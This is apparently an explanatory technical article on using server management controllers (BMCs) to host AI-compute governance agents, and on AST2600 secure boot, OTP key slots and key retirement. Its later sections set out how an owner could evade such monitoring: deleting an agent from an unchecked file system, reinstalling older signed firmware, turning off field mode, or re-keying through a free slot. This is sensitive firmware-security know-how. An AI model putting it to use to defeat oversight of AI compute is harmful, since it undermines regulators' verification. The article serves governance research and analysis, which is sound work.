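# Owner control of baseboard management controller firmware and secure-boot keys

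## What a management controller does and why it is proposed for governing AI compute

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main circuit board, separate from the processors that do the server's work. It has its own processor, runs its own software from its own flash memory, and usually has its own network port. Data-centre staff use BMCs to switch servers on and off, monitor their temperatures and update them, often thousands at a time and from another building. Nearly every data-centre server has one, including the servers full of graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

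BMCs have come up in debates about AI regulation because proposals to limit or monitor large training runs need a way for an outside party to check what the hardware is doing without relying on the operator's claims. New chips could carry the checking equipment, but they take years to arrive. The BMC is already in the machine, already measures power, and can switch the machine off. *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore lists it among the existing parts that could be used for this purpose. However, the BMC belongs to the server's owner, who often has the right, and sometimes the technical means, to replace everything that runs on it.

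### The controller and its powers

*nvidia-pcm* (Singh, 2026), which describes one component of NVIDIA's BMC software, lists a BMC's usual duties as power control, health monitoring, remote console access and firmware management. Power control means an administrator can start, stop or reset a server whose operating system has crashed, because the BMC drives the same electrical signals as the power button on the front. Health monitoring covers readings such as temperatures, voltages and fan speeds. The remote console shows the server's screen to the administrator and sends their keystrokes to the server. The BMC can also write new firmware to other parts of the machine, often including the chip the main processors boot from.

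A baseboard management controller (BMC) works independently of the host, meaning the server's main processors and the operating system on them. It runs on standby power, so it keeps working while the host is off. Wiping the host's disks does not affect it, and a customer who rents time on the server normally has no access to it. These properties make it attractive to anyone who wants to monitor a server from the inside.

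The BMC's job is harder in an AI server, which Singh describes as combining many GPUs with fast links between them, specialised power delivery and aggressive cooling. The BMC firmware needs a correct description of this hardware to monitor it properly. NVIDIA's BMC firmware is a version of OpenBMC, an open-source Linux distribution for BMCs. OpenBMC divides its work among many small programs, which share their readings over a message bus. Singh contributed a program that reads the server's product name from the bus at start-up, selects the matching configuration file and exits. Previously, NVIDIA had to build, test and release a separate firmware image for each variant of a server, even when the variants shared 90% or more of their hardware. Now a new variant needs a configuration file of about 30 lines.

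Singh's paper is about build engineering, not governance, but the design it describes is relevant to governance. Adding a program that reads power figures off the bus is routine on a system like this, and a single image could carry the program to a whole family of servers. Removing it is just as routine for anyone who can build and install an image.

On many boards, the BMC is a chip soldered in place. Others put the BMC and security chips on a standard plug-in card called the datacenter secure control module (DC-SCM). Petrie and Aarne point out that the same card can work with different motherboards, and that an operator can upgrade the security hardware by replacing the card and keeping the motherboard. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs, uses a card about 10% smaller than the standard one but with the same electrical interfaces.

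### Firmware, signatures and keys

Firmware is the software a device loads from its own memory chips when it receives power, such as the OpenBMC image in a BMC's flash. Reflashing means writing a different image to that flash, as when a company replaces the vendor's firmware on a new server with its own build.

Digital signatures keep strangers from doing the same. The firmware's publisher holds a private key, which is a secret number, and hands out a matching public key. To sign a firmware image, the publisher computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the image changes) and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. If an intruder adds a back door to a copy of the signed firmware, the copy fails this check.

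Secure boot runs this check every time the device starts. Each stage of firmware checks the next, which runs only if its signature matches a trusted key. The chain has to begin with code that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. A typical example is a small boot program that the chip maker fixes permanently in the silicon.

Re-keying means changing which public keys the device accepts, and therefore whose signed firmware it will run. If the hardware allows it, a company that buys used servers might replace the previous owner's public key with its own. The BMC then runs images signed by the company and rejects those signed by the previous owner. With secure boot on, firmware that an owner flashes without a valid signature will not start.

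Petrie and Aarne cite secure boot as a reason to put governance functions in firmware rather than ordinary software. A device with secure boot, they write, runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. With rollback protection, it also rejects old versions by requiring the version number to exceed a value stored in secure memory. They add that a well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make an unprotected device skip the signature check. In their account, the manufacturer holds the signing key. On a BMC, other parties may hold it instead, and the case for putting a governance agent there depends heavily on who does.

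### What a governance agent would have to do

A governance agent is software that reports on or limits the use of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) on behalf of a party other than the owner. That party, the governing authority, might be a regulator, a treaty body, or a manufacturer acting for either. The agent must take measurements, keep time, report its measurements or withhold permission to run, and accept new rules only from those entitled to make them.

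A BMC looks strongest at measurement because it already has access to the board's power readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a test of how well such readings reveal AI training. The test used nine readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, which were disguised and new to the classifier.

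Rahman and Tajdari collected their data through a software library on the host, so an agent on the BMC would need its own route to the same readings, and how many of the nine it could get would depend on the board. Their results also assume that the owner cannot switch off or falsify the readings, or feed invented ones to the monitor, and they say software alone cannot guarantee this. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), a privileged user on the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current commercial GPUs. Moving the monitor to the BMC would take it off the host but not out of the owner's reach.

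Power readings have limits even when they are honest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model a chip's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the rate of operations, r the energy each operation costs, and P₀ the overhead from idle circuits, cooling and so on. A meter shows only P. A lot of cheap operations and a few expensive ones can produce the same reading, and the operator influences the cost through the choice of number format, the data and the voltage. From measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs they work out how much hidden computation a power record would fail to exclude, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The worst case is 1.16, more than the whole machine, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared work. That figure is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but an adversarial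 schedule that matched the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. Only with strong extra conditions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, does the bound fall to 0.059.

Kimpson and colleagues assume a separate meter that the operator cannot touch. An agent with only a BMC's power sensor would have the same ambiguity and a less trustworthy sensor.

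Timekeeping matters because permission to run has to expire. In the licensing scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, an accelerator needs a new licence periodically, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that is still acceptable. The accelerator stops if its licence expires or the installed version is too old. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the machine needs no internet connection. With three-month licences, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but very short licences are a burden on operators. The scheme fails if the owner can turn back the clock. A counter of the chip's working cycles could replace the clock, but an operator might then secretly leave chips idle to save up their allowance of cycles.

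A BMC could enforce an expired licence crudely, by cutting the host's power. Alternatively, an agent might only report, signing a statement of what it measured and leaving the consequences to the authority. This choice affects how updates must work. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates suffice for an agent that only reports, since each report states which version of the rules it applied. An agent that enforces rules has to make the owner install new ones. In both cases, the agent should accept an update only if the right parties have authorised it (several of them jointly, in some designs), because an owner who can install updates alone can install one that stops the agent from reporting or enforcing anything.

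### The proposal to repurpose the BMC

*Part II* is the technical volume of a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The report is about flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a system made up of a "guarantee processor", which monitors an accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider building these into new accelerators, adding them to existing ones, changing the firmware of parts already present, and relying on software alone.

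The second option includes replacing the BMC with a purpose-built version, and a table of components to repurpose lists the DC-SCM. The DC-SCM's advantages are mostly practical conveniences. It matters less to the accelerator's performance than other candidates do, so changing it is less likely to disrupt anything. An operator can swap the standard card for a flexHEG version. The module already has access to information such as the board's power use, and because it connects over PCIe, the general-purpose bus inside the server, it might also be able to read the accelerator's memory directly.

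That last advantage is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne say elsewhere in the report that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake such reads as they pass through other components, and that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode currently blocks those from third-party devices.

The main drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the module sits off the main data path. Data for a training run moves between accelerators over dedicated links and network cards. A guarantee processor on that path can inspect or stop the traffic. A BMC relies on sensors and status messages, which an attacker may find easier to falsify. The card is also easy to swap, which helps an owner who wants to remove it.

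For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller, the card that connects accelerators to the wider network, the most promising component for third parties to modify, and they base their research roadmap on it. The BMC is closer to a fallback. Changing a network card or an AI chip would need extensive help from the companies that design or run them, while changing a peripheral part such as the BMC would need less. If those companies offer little help, Petrie and Aarne think it pragmatic to work on the least disruptive parts and accept weaker security and fewer capabilities.

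### Why anyone would settle for a retrofit

Equipment inside the accelerator would be more secure and have better data, but the argument against waiting for it is that it would take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. They then use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which suggests that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins serious work, so a project that began in late 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and the second half of 2034.

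The range is uncertain. NVIDIA does not publish its design timelines, and the report itself calls the 1-to-4-year figure rough. The Epoch figure depends on the stock of computing power continuing to grow at its current rate; if growth slows, old chips will stay relevant for longer. It is also an estimate of when old chips fall behind the frontier, and many will still be running after that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. Aarne also contributed to that estimate, so it provides little independent confirmation.

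Petrie and Aarne noted that companies had planned massive data-centre construction for 2025 to 2030, and that AI development after 2030 may happen on the same hardware. A retrofit could reach those machines, as well as accelerators in countries that cannot legally buy the newest NVIDIA chips and so would never receive a redesigned one. They guess that a flexHEG retrofit or firmware update would take 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly, which overlaps with the optimistic end of the estimate for new chips. The wider coverage is therefore more certain than the time saved, which could be several years or almost nothing.

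### The BMC in the 2026 literature

Work on hardware governance in 2026 has mostly focused on mechanisms that don't use the BMC. Ansari sorts the field into 20 mechanisms, from cloud billing records to off-switches in the silicon, and uses the BMC in none of them. Ansari places the mechanism closest to a governance agent, remote attestation tied to licences, on a co-processor in the AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. The table has rows for on-chip verification, off-chip verification and firmware-based licensing (which three of the eight include), but no row for BMCs.

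Some researchers want to build controls into the chip itself. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose controls on the GPU's internal memory system that cut its performance by up to 80% in simulation, and they assume that an attacker cannot alter on-chip hardware. Others want to use equipment that the operator does not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes separate power sensors and network taps. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from dedicated current sensors on an NVIDIA H200, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector record hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

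A BMC falls between these approaches because it is outside the accelerator but still on the owner's board. Kimpson and colleagues probably give the best explanation for the lack of interest. They write that monitoring based on readings from silicon the operator controls relies on tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet. Attested firmware is firmware whose identity a remote party can check, and BMC firmware could in principle qualify.

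The published case for the idea consists of a table entry and some remarks in one 2025 report, which ranks another component higher. The idea is still worth examining because the hardware is installed almost everywhere and the other options are slow or expensive. Most of its weaknesses as a sensor are matters of degree. Ownership is the harder problem, since the agent would be one program in a firmware image on a machine that belongs to the company under supervision. It is an open question whether the agent can stay installed when the owner may lawfully choose the firmware.

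## How the AST2600 checks BMC firmware at boot

A governance agent stays on a server only as long as the BMC runs firmware that contains it. On many servers the BMC is an AST2600, a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED that can refuse to start firmware without the right signature. How far this protects an agent depends on which parts of the firmware the signatures cover and whether anyone has switched the checks on.

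The AST2600 keeps its security settings in one-time programmable (OTP) memory, where each bit can change only once. Kane-Chen-AS, an ASPEED engineer who documented this memory for the hardware emulator QEMU, says it stores configuration, keys and user data. The keys include root keys, the public keys that the chip uses to check the first replaceable piece of firmware.

### One start-up, step by step

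Jeffery (2022), in *Security Working Group meeting*, described four steps in OpenBMC's start-up on the AST2600. He had worked at IBM on the project's secure boot support, which follows a design from Engel's *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (2019). The table combines the two accounts.

| What does the checking | What it checks | Where the public key is | What follows a failure in IBM's design |
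|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code in the silicon | The SPL, the first replaceable stage | OTP memory (root key) | The BMC tries its backup image |
| The SPL | U-Boot, the full bootloader | Inside the SPL image (second-layer key) | The BMC tries its backup image |
| U-Boot | Linux kernel, device tree and initial file system | Inside the U-Boot image | The BMC tries its backup image |
| The Linux kernel | The main file system | Depends on what the builder adds | Depends on what the builder adds |

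When the BMC receives power, its processor first runs the root of trust, a short program in the chip's read-only memory (ROM). This program copies the secondary program loader (SPL) from flash into memory inside the chip and checks the copy. Running the checked copy prevents an attacker with wires on the flash chip from supplying a good SPL for the check and a bad one to run.

The signature has to use the algorithms that the OTP settings specify. OpenBMC's *otp_info.h*, a script-generated table of those settings, lists RSA signatures with keys of 1,024 to 4,096 bits and SHA hash functions from SHA-224 to SHA-512. In *Create AST2600 OTP image*, a message to the OpenBMC developers, ASPEED engineer Lin (2021) explains that the builder programs a public key into OTP memory and signs the SPL with the matching private key.

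If the signature is good, the SPL runs and loads U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, into the BMC's main memory. The SPL checks U-Boot with a second-layer key carried in the SPL image. U-Boot then does the same for a package containing the Linux kernel, the device tree (which describes the hardware to the kernel) and a small file system for early start-up. U-Boot and the kernel package are both stored in U-Boot's own format, FIT.

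Each stage therefore contains the public key that verifies the next one. Whoever signs the SPL decides whose U-Boot the BMC will run, and whoever signs U-Boot decides whose kernel it will run. The private keys can belong to different companies, but the holder of the root private key can overrule the others by signing an SPL that contains a different U-Boot key.

Responses to a failure vary more than the table suggests. Engel lists tests in which a bad signature on the SPL, U-Boot or the kernel package should make the BMC switch to a backup image. In the tutorial *Secure Boot & Image Signing*, the boot process halts instead. Boards could differ because the settings in OpenBMC's table include an option to boot from an alternate copy. On the chip's A2 and A3 revisions, another option makes the chip wait for firmware over a serial line when the normal boot fails. Someone replying to Lin in the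 *Create AST2600 OTP image* thread argues that each platform's designers should be free to choose these settings.

Engel's design also has a deliberate exception for debugging and recovery. A board may have a security jumper, a small connector that, in the right position, lets the SPL start a U-Boot with a bad signature and lets U-Boot start an unsigned kernel. The ROM code still checks the SPL. Somebody has to move the jumper by hand, so the server's owner can use it but a remote intruder can't.

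### The signature rule and one altered byte

U-Boot's documentation describes verification as obtaining the public key, extracting the signature from the package, hashing the image and checking that the signature matches the hash. In symbols, for an image m with signature s and a public key pk:

h = H(m)

run m only if Verify(pk, h, s) = true

With RSA, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The signer uses the hash function H to compute a hash h, pads it to a standard length to get p(h), and computes the signature s = p(h)ᵈ mod n. The device checks that sᵉ mod n = p(h). Computing s without d is infeasible for large n.

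A FIT package contains a separate hash for each image inside it, and the signature covers a configuration that includes those hashes. U-Boot must therefore check that every image matches its hash and that the configuration's signature is valid.

If an intruder gains write access to the flash and changes one byte of the Linux kernel, the checks by the ROM code and the SPL still pass at the next boot, because the SPL and U-Boot are intact. U-Boot then hashes the kernel and does not start it, because the hash differs from the recorded value.

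An intruder who changes a single byte of the kernel could also replace its recorded hash, but that changes the configuration, so the configuration's signature fails. Signing it again requires a private key that the intruder doesn't have. The intruder could use a different key pair and write its public key into the U-Boot image, but the SPL would then reject the altered U-Boot. Re-signing U-Boot in the same way would mean changing the key inside the SPL, which would then fail verification against the root key. The intruder cannot edit the ROM code or reverse programmed bits in OTP memory, so getting the altered SPL accepted would require the root private key.

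An older image with a genuine signature still passes every check, so an owner could reinstall a release that predates the vendor's governance agent. The OTP settings for the A2 and A3 revisions include a field for rollback protection, but the builder has to use it.

### The separate check when an update is installed

OpenBMC has another signature check, which runs when an administrator installs an update. *BMC Image Signing Proposal* (anoo, 2018) reported that developers wanted two checks, one before the BMC writes an image to flash and one before it boots from it. Alexander Amelkin, a developer at the server company YADRO, replied that only the first was really necessary. He argued that BMCs usually run in secured environments and that tampering with the flash by any route other than the BMC's own firmware was very unlikely. Jeffery disagreed because the host can also communicate with the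 BMC, and a flaw in the software that handles those messages could let an intruder write to the flash.

Amelkin's argument is reasonable if the threat is an outsider. For a governance agent, though, the threat is the machine's owner, who can bypass an install-time check by attaching a flash programmer to the chip.

OpenBMC's *image_verify.cpp* checks updates at install time. An update contains image files with their signatures, a public key, and a manifest with details such as the version. The BMC tries the public keys it already trusts, stored in /etc/activationdata, until one verifies both the manifest and the update's public key. It then uses the update's key to check the image files, which include U-Boot, the kernel and the main file system.

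These trusted keys are ordinary files and need not be related to the root keys in OTP memory. If an owner with administrator rights adds a public key to the directory and signs an update with the matching private key, the install-time check accepts the update. But if the board has secure boot on and the new SPL lacks a signature from the root key's holder, the ROM code rejects the SPL at the next restart, and the owner can't run the installed firmware.

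The install-time check does not run again until the next update, so it won't detect changes an intruder makes to the main file system after installation. The boot-time check may not cover that file system either.

A failed check also did not always prevent installation. In 2019 a developer signed an image with a company key instead of the default one, and the BMC logged a failed signature but installed the image. Yu (2019), in *Image verfication failure doesn't prevent BMC update*, replied that "field mode", a setting for machines that have left the factory, was probably off. An earlier change by Othayoth, in *Signature validation failure handling based on field mode*, made a bad signature block an update only when field mode was enabled. OpenBMC's update documentation describes field mode as a one-way setting but also gives commands that an administrator can use to turn it off.

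Another weakness is the default private signing key, which the project includes in its public code repository, as anoo proposed. Companies are supposed to replace this key in production builds. If a company forgets, its BMCs will accept updates signed by anyone who has downloaded the code.

### What the signed chain leaves out

The chain that OpenBMC provides ends with the kernel package, but the programs that do most of the BMC's work come later, in the main file system. The simpler of OpenBMC's two flash layouts has separate areas for U-Boot, the kernel, a read-only file system and a read-write file system. In the 2018 discussion, Jeffery noted that the main file system is typically not part of the FIT package, so U-Boot doesn't check it.

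This was still true of the shared project a few years later. When Jeffery (2021) asked about progress in *Security Working Group meeting*, another developer reported a consensus that OpenBMC supported secure boot only up to the Linux kernel. Reynolds (2022), in *Security Working Group meeting*, recorded interest in checking the rest with two Linux features, dm-verity and IMA, but no agreement to use either. Companies that build their own versions of OpenBMC may have added such checks since.

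A builder has several ways to extend the chain:

- The simplest is to put the whole main file system inside the signed kernel package. Vernon Mauery described a plan of this kind in the 2018 discussion, with U-Boot checking everything before Linux started.
- With dm-verity, the kernel checks each block of a read-only file system as it reads it. The block hashes form a tree, and the builder only has to protect the hash at the top. Joel Stanley pointed out in 2018 that dm-verity works on block devices, while the machines that OpenBMC then supported used raw flash. Other developers suggested workarounds that they had not tried.
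- IMA checks individual files, and can enforce a rule that the BMC runs only programs with valid signatures. Jeffery considered dm-verity simpler, but thought IMA better suited to file systems that change while the BMC is running.

Stored settings are harder to protect because the BMC has to change its own network addresses, passwords and preferences, so a publisher cannot sign them in advance. In OpenBMC, the writable area includes the directories /etc, /var and /home, which a factory reset clears. Stewart Smith, an IBM engineer, recommended that the BMC refuse to run programs from this area and treat configuration files with suspicion.

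U-Boot has its own saved settings. Mauery wanted to treat these as completely untrusted and use them only for hints, such as which of two images to try first. He also worried that a user might interrupt U-Boot during start-up and, for example, pass different instructions to a properly signed kernel. This could undermine the later checks without changing any of the signed data.

Secure boot also does little to control programs after they start. An intruder who exploits a bug in a running service can change what the BMC does until the next restart, and an administrator can stop a service with a single command, both without invalidating any boot signature.

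The natural way to write a governance agent is as an ordinary OpenBMC service, like the program Singh added to NVIDIA's firmware. The agent would be stored in the main file system and its settings in the writable area. If a board has secure boot on but does not check the main file system, an owner could delete the agent without changing the SPL, U-Boot or kernel. The BMC would still pass every signature check and start normally.

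Putting the agent in the signed kernel package, or using dm-verity with a signed top hash, would prevent that. Neither measure would stop the owner from disabling the agent through the settings that decide which services start. OpenBMC's instructions for leaving field mode work roughly this way, by re-enabling part of the file system with a command and restarting. An agent's designers would have to restrict both what firmware the BMC can load and what administrators can do while it is running.

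### Who switches secure boot on, and since when

An AST2600 boots without secure boot by default. Stanley (2021) said so in *ARM*, a discussion of a Linux patch, and called this "not a problem" in reply to a reviewer who suggested logging a message whenever secure boot was off. The builder turns secure boot on by setting a bit in OTP memory.

The chip also has a secure boot strap, a pin whose voltage at power-on selects a setting, and another OTP bit determines whether the chip ignores it. Engel says builders can connect this pin to a jumper "if physical attacks are not a concern". On such a board, anyone who can open the case could probably turn secure boot off. A vendor that wants to stop the owner from doing this would have the chip ignore the pin.

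IBM uses a different pin to control whether its Power10 servers accept a development key, which engineers use for test firmware. Jeffery (2023), in *meta-ibm*, explains that IBM preferred this to retiring the key permanently in OTP memory. Engel had required builders to use one of these methods to disable such keys before selling the machine. Two boards with the same chip and firmware can therefore enforce different rules.

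Signing the firmware and enforcing the signatures are also separate decisions. An August 2021 change recorded in *meta-ibm* made the OpenBMC build for IBM's Power10 servers sign its SPL (Jeffery, 2021). The signed SPL also starts on a chip with secure boot off, so IBM could ship it first and turn on secure boot later. In gBMC's *socsec sign.bbclass*, a build file in Google's repository for BMC code, SPL signing is off unless a builder enables it. Signing then uses a 4,096-bit RSA key with SHA-512 by default, and the build stops if the signed SPL fails a test against the planned OTP contents.

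A server that shipped with secure boot off could in principle start enforcing signatures later, if someone programs its OTP memory correctly and installs matching firmware. This could help with retrofitting servers for governance. However, a signed image on a server proves little about what other firmware the server would run, because secure boot may still be off.

A patch by Stanley (*ARM*, 2022) makes Linux on the BMC report whether secure boot is on and whether the chip used a low-security key. The report is useful to an administrator who trusts the BMC, but not to an inspector who doesn't, because with secure boot off the owner could install a kernel that always reports it as on. Proving remotely what the BMC booted requires something more, such as a TPM, a security chip that signs reports of the boot.

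Support for these checks arrived gradually. In January 2018, U-Boot on OpenBMC machines checked the kernel package for corruption but not for a signature, and in August 2019 Engel wrote that OpenBMC did not yet support secure boot on ASPEED chips. Facebook had added a form of it to its own version. The change of August 2021 added SPL signing for IBM's machines, although an introduction published with Engel's design in 2024 gives the date as 2023. According to Jeffery, by February 2022 the SPL could check U-Boot and U-Boot could check the kernel wherever a builder had enabled signing. U-Boot itself could record these checks in a TPM from version 2024.01.

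Documentation lagged behind the code, and in December 2021 Jeffery advised builders to study IBM's configuration as an example. Many AST2600 boards probably shipped before their makers had an easy way to use the feature, though there is no published count of how many have it switched on.

### The AST2700

ASPEED's successor chip, the AST2700, also boots in stages but has a different root of trust. Wang (2024), an ASPEED engineer, states in *drivers/crypto*, a change to U-Boot, that the new family includes Caliptra 1.0, a root-of-trust design that chip makers can build into larger chips. Caliptra can check signatures for the rest of the chip, and Wang tested it on FIT packages signed with ECDSA-384, which uses elliptic curves instead of RSA. According to U-Boot's *IBex AST2700*, the SPL now runs on a small, separate processor core and loads the next bootloaders for the main processor.

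The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, a 2026 tutorial, calls the AST2700 the first 64-bit ARM BMC chip with Caliptra. Some of the supporting software was still experimental that year. The patch proposal *hw/arm*, posted in April 2026 for other developers to comment on the approach, connected QEMU to an external Caliptra emulator because QEMU had none of its own.

QEMU's *ast27x0* boot code can start the newer AST2700 from a Caliptra manifest, which identifies the images to load, with the FIT route as an alternative. The images it prepares from the manifest are bootloaders and firmware for the chip's other processors. As on the AST2600, checking OpenBMC's main file system, where an ordinary governance agent would be installed, is therefore probably left to the builder.

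## How signing keys are installed, retired and replaced

An AST2600 with secure boot on runs only an SPL that matches a root key, and the SPL controls what runs after it. An owner that wants lasting control of the firmware, such as a company that buys used servers, therefore needs its own root key in the chip's OTP memory. The memory has room for several root keys, so a vendor can leave space for later owners. If the vendor permanently locks the memory instead, later owners can't add their keys and so can't take over the firmware.

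### Eight numbered slots

A key slot is a numbered place for a root key. The tutorial *Secure Boot & Image Signing* says the AST2600 typically has four, but the source code of ASPEED's own programming tool, which is in OpenBMC (2021), suggests eight. Each root key has a three-bit number, from 0 to 7, and the tool's command for retiring a key accepts the same range. The chip has eight retirement bits, one per number, plus eight spares in case a bit fails to program. One routine keeps only the last two bits of a key number, as if there were four keys, but this appears to be a mistake because the rest of the file handles eight. Version 2.0.0 of the tool, which OpenBMC adopted in 2022, still uses three bits.

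The tutorial also says that the builder programs a hash of the public key. ASPEED's tool instead reads the key's full modulus (n in the RSA formula) from the memory and treats the exponent, e, as fixed at 65,537. The modulus of a 4,096-bit key takes 512 bytes, so eight of them would fill half of the memory's 8,192-byte data region. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain a limit of four either.

A slot is a label. The data region begins with a list of up to 16 entries, each giving a key's type, number, length and location, and a flag marks the last entry. Root keys share this list with keys for other purposes, such as decrypting firmware. The list stays readable even when the builder has hidden the keys, so a prospective buyer who can run the tool can see which numbers are free.

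### Programming the memory

To install keys, a builder lists them in a configuration file, and an ASPEED utility turns the file into an OTP image. Google's gBMC build files can run this step automatically. A U-Boot command then writes the image into the chip, or an engineer sends it over a serial cable.

Before writing, the U-Boot command checks that:

- the image is for the right revision of the chip
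- its checksum is correct
- the relevant parts of the memory are unlocked
- no requested change would reverse a programmed bit.

Anyone can compute the checksum, so none of these checks proves who made the image. Control over the keys therefore depends on who can run the command and what the builder has locked.

A programmed bit is permanent because writing it physically changes the chip, which has no way to erase it. Bits in half of the data region's 32-bit words start at 0 and can only change to 1, while those in the other half start at 1 and can only change to 0. An owner therefore can't overwrite the vendor's key with its own, since two unrelated 4,096-bit moduli differ in about 2,048 places and about 1,024 of those changes would go in the forbidden direction. The owner could still ruin the vendor's key by programming some of the key's unprogrammed bits, unless the vendor has locked that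 part of the memory.

Unlike keys, some start-up settings, called straps, can be switched back after they are changed. On most revisions of the chip, each strap has six one-way bits, and each bit the builder programs flips the setting, so it can change up to six times.

The locks are one-way bits too:

| Lock | What nobody can do once it is set |
|---|---|
| Data region, including a separately locked "secure" part | Add a key or change the key list |
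| Configuration region | Change most settings, such as turning secure boot on |
| Retirement field | Retire a key |
| Straps | Change a strap |
| Whole memory | Change anything |

Locking the configuration region leaves the retirement field and the version counter used for rollback protection writable. A vendor can therefore retire a leaked key years after selling the machine, but a buyer with a suitable key can also retire the vendor's keys. To prevent this, the vendor has to set the separate lock, which an older version of the tool in OpenBMC labels as write protection for the "key retire region". The vendor must set it before locking the configuration region, because the lock bits are stored there.

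### The retirement rule

Retiring a key makes the chip reject it permanently. In 2023, after IBM's programming utility kept hanging, ASPEED engineer Neal Liu found that IBM's configuration file contained a line to retire a key while secure boot was off. In messages that Jeffery recorded, Liu explained that with secure boot on, the hardware detects which key the BMC has booted with and can retire only keys with lower numbers. Any other request to retire a key leaves the memory busy, and the utility waits forever. IBM had not meant to retire a key, so it deleted the line.

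If b is the number of the key that verified the running SPL, then the chip can retire key r only if

r < b

A BMC can retire only keys with lower numbers than the key it booted with. If it booted with key 3, it can retire keys 0, 1 and 2, but if it booted with key 0, it can't retire any. Nobody can retire key 7, because no key has a higher number. This rule stops an owner from accidentally retiring the only key that works, and it stops a thief with an old private key from using it to retire the replacement.

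ASPEED's tool applies the same test before it tries to retire a key. However, Liu described the limit as part of the hardware, so an owner can't get around it by editing the tool.

Under this rule, a BMC still running on key 0 can't retire key 0, so the owner has to program the new key, boot firmware signed with it, and then retire the old one. The tutorial instead puts the new key and the retirement of the old one into a single OTP image, and signs firmware with the new key only afterwards, so its procedure would probably hang as IBM's did.

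ASPEED later added another way to disable a key. According to OpenBMC's change log, a July 2022 command called "invalid" changes the key's type in the list to 0 or 15, neither of which denotes a root key. The log entry includes no limit on which keys the command can disable. If the numbering rule doesn't apply to the command, a high number protects a key only when the key list is locked.

### A free slot above the vendor's keys

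Suppose a company buys a server and wants to run its own firmware. The vendor's keys are in slots 0 and 1, slot 2 is free, and the vendor has locked neither the data region nor the retirement field.

1. The company generates a key pair and programs the public key as key 2.
2. It signs an SPL with the matching private key, signs the later stages to match, and writes the complete image to flash.
3. When the BMC restarts, the chip finds that the SPL's signature matches key 2 and runs it.
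4. The company retires keys 0 and 1, which the rule allows because the BMC has booted with key 2.

The chip now rejects any SPL signed only by the vendor, including an old copy in the backup flash, so the company should replace that copy before retiring the keys. The company can still use the vendor's updates if it re-signs the SPL with its own key.

The first step may be difficult because the BMC is still running the vendor's firmware. If the vendor's bootloader lacks the programming command and the vendor has blocked the other routes to the memory, the company can't use the free slot.

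The flag that marks the last entry in the key list might also prevent the company from adding a key, because ASPEED's tool stops reading there. If the vendor's two keys are the only entries, the flag is in the second one, where bits start at 1, so the company can change it to 0 and add a third entry. If the vendor had installed only one key, the flag would be in the first entry, where a bit that has been changed to 1 can't be changed back. If the chip's boot code also stops at the flag, a vendor that installs only one key might unintentionally prevent any more from being added.

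Every change of ownership uses up slots. If each owner wants a main key and a spare, eight slots are enough for the vendor and three later owners. If an owner chose slot 7, the next buyer could add a key in a free lower slot and run its own firmware, but could never use the retirement field to remove the seller's key.

### No slot that the buyer can use

Suppose instead that the vendor has filled all eight slots with its own keys, or has used only two and locked the data region. In either case, the buyer can't add a key. It may be able to retire some of the vendor's keys, but this doesn't free their slots. The buyer has none of the vendor's private keys, so it can't sign an SPL that the chip will accept, and the vendor still controls what firmware the server runs.

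In a November 2020 discussion among OpenBMC developers, Patrick Williams wrote that the AST2600 seemed to offer little support for changing keys, which he found "fairly concerning". Mauery (2020), an Intel engineer, agreed in *Secure boot/signed images and GPL code*. He wrote that a new owner can take over a chip that still has free key regions by adding a key and deprecating the earlier ones. If the vendor has programmed every key, he wrote, the machine can't pass to a new owner, by which he meant a new party providing the firmware. According to ASPEED's 2023 explanation, a key added this way must also have a higher number than the keys it replaces.

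Mauery called storing and provisioning keys the hardest part of any cryptographic system and invited ideas for the AST2700, which ASPEED had yet to release. Reynolds (2020), an IBM developer replying in the same thread, noted that secure transfer of ownership was already under discussion in the security project of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. Williams had mentioned proposals to handle key changes with a second device, but neither Mauery's reply nor Reynolds's offered a fix for AST2600 chips whose slots were already full.

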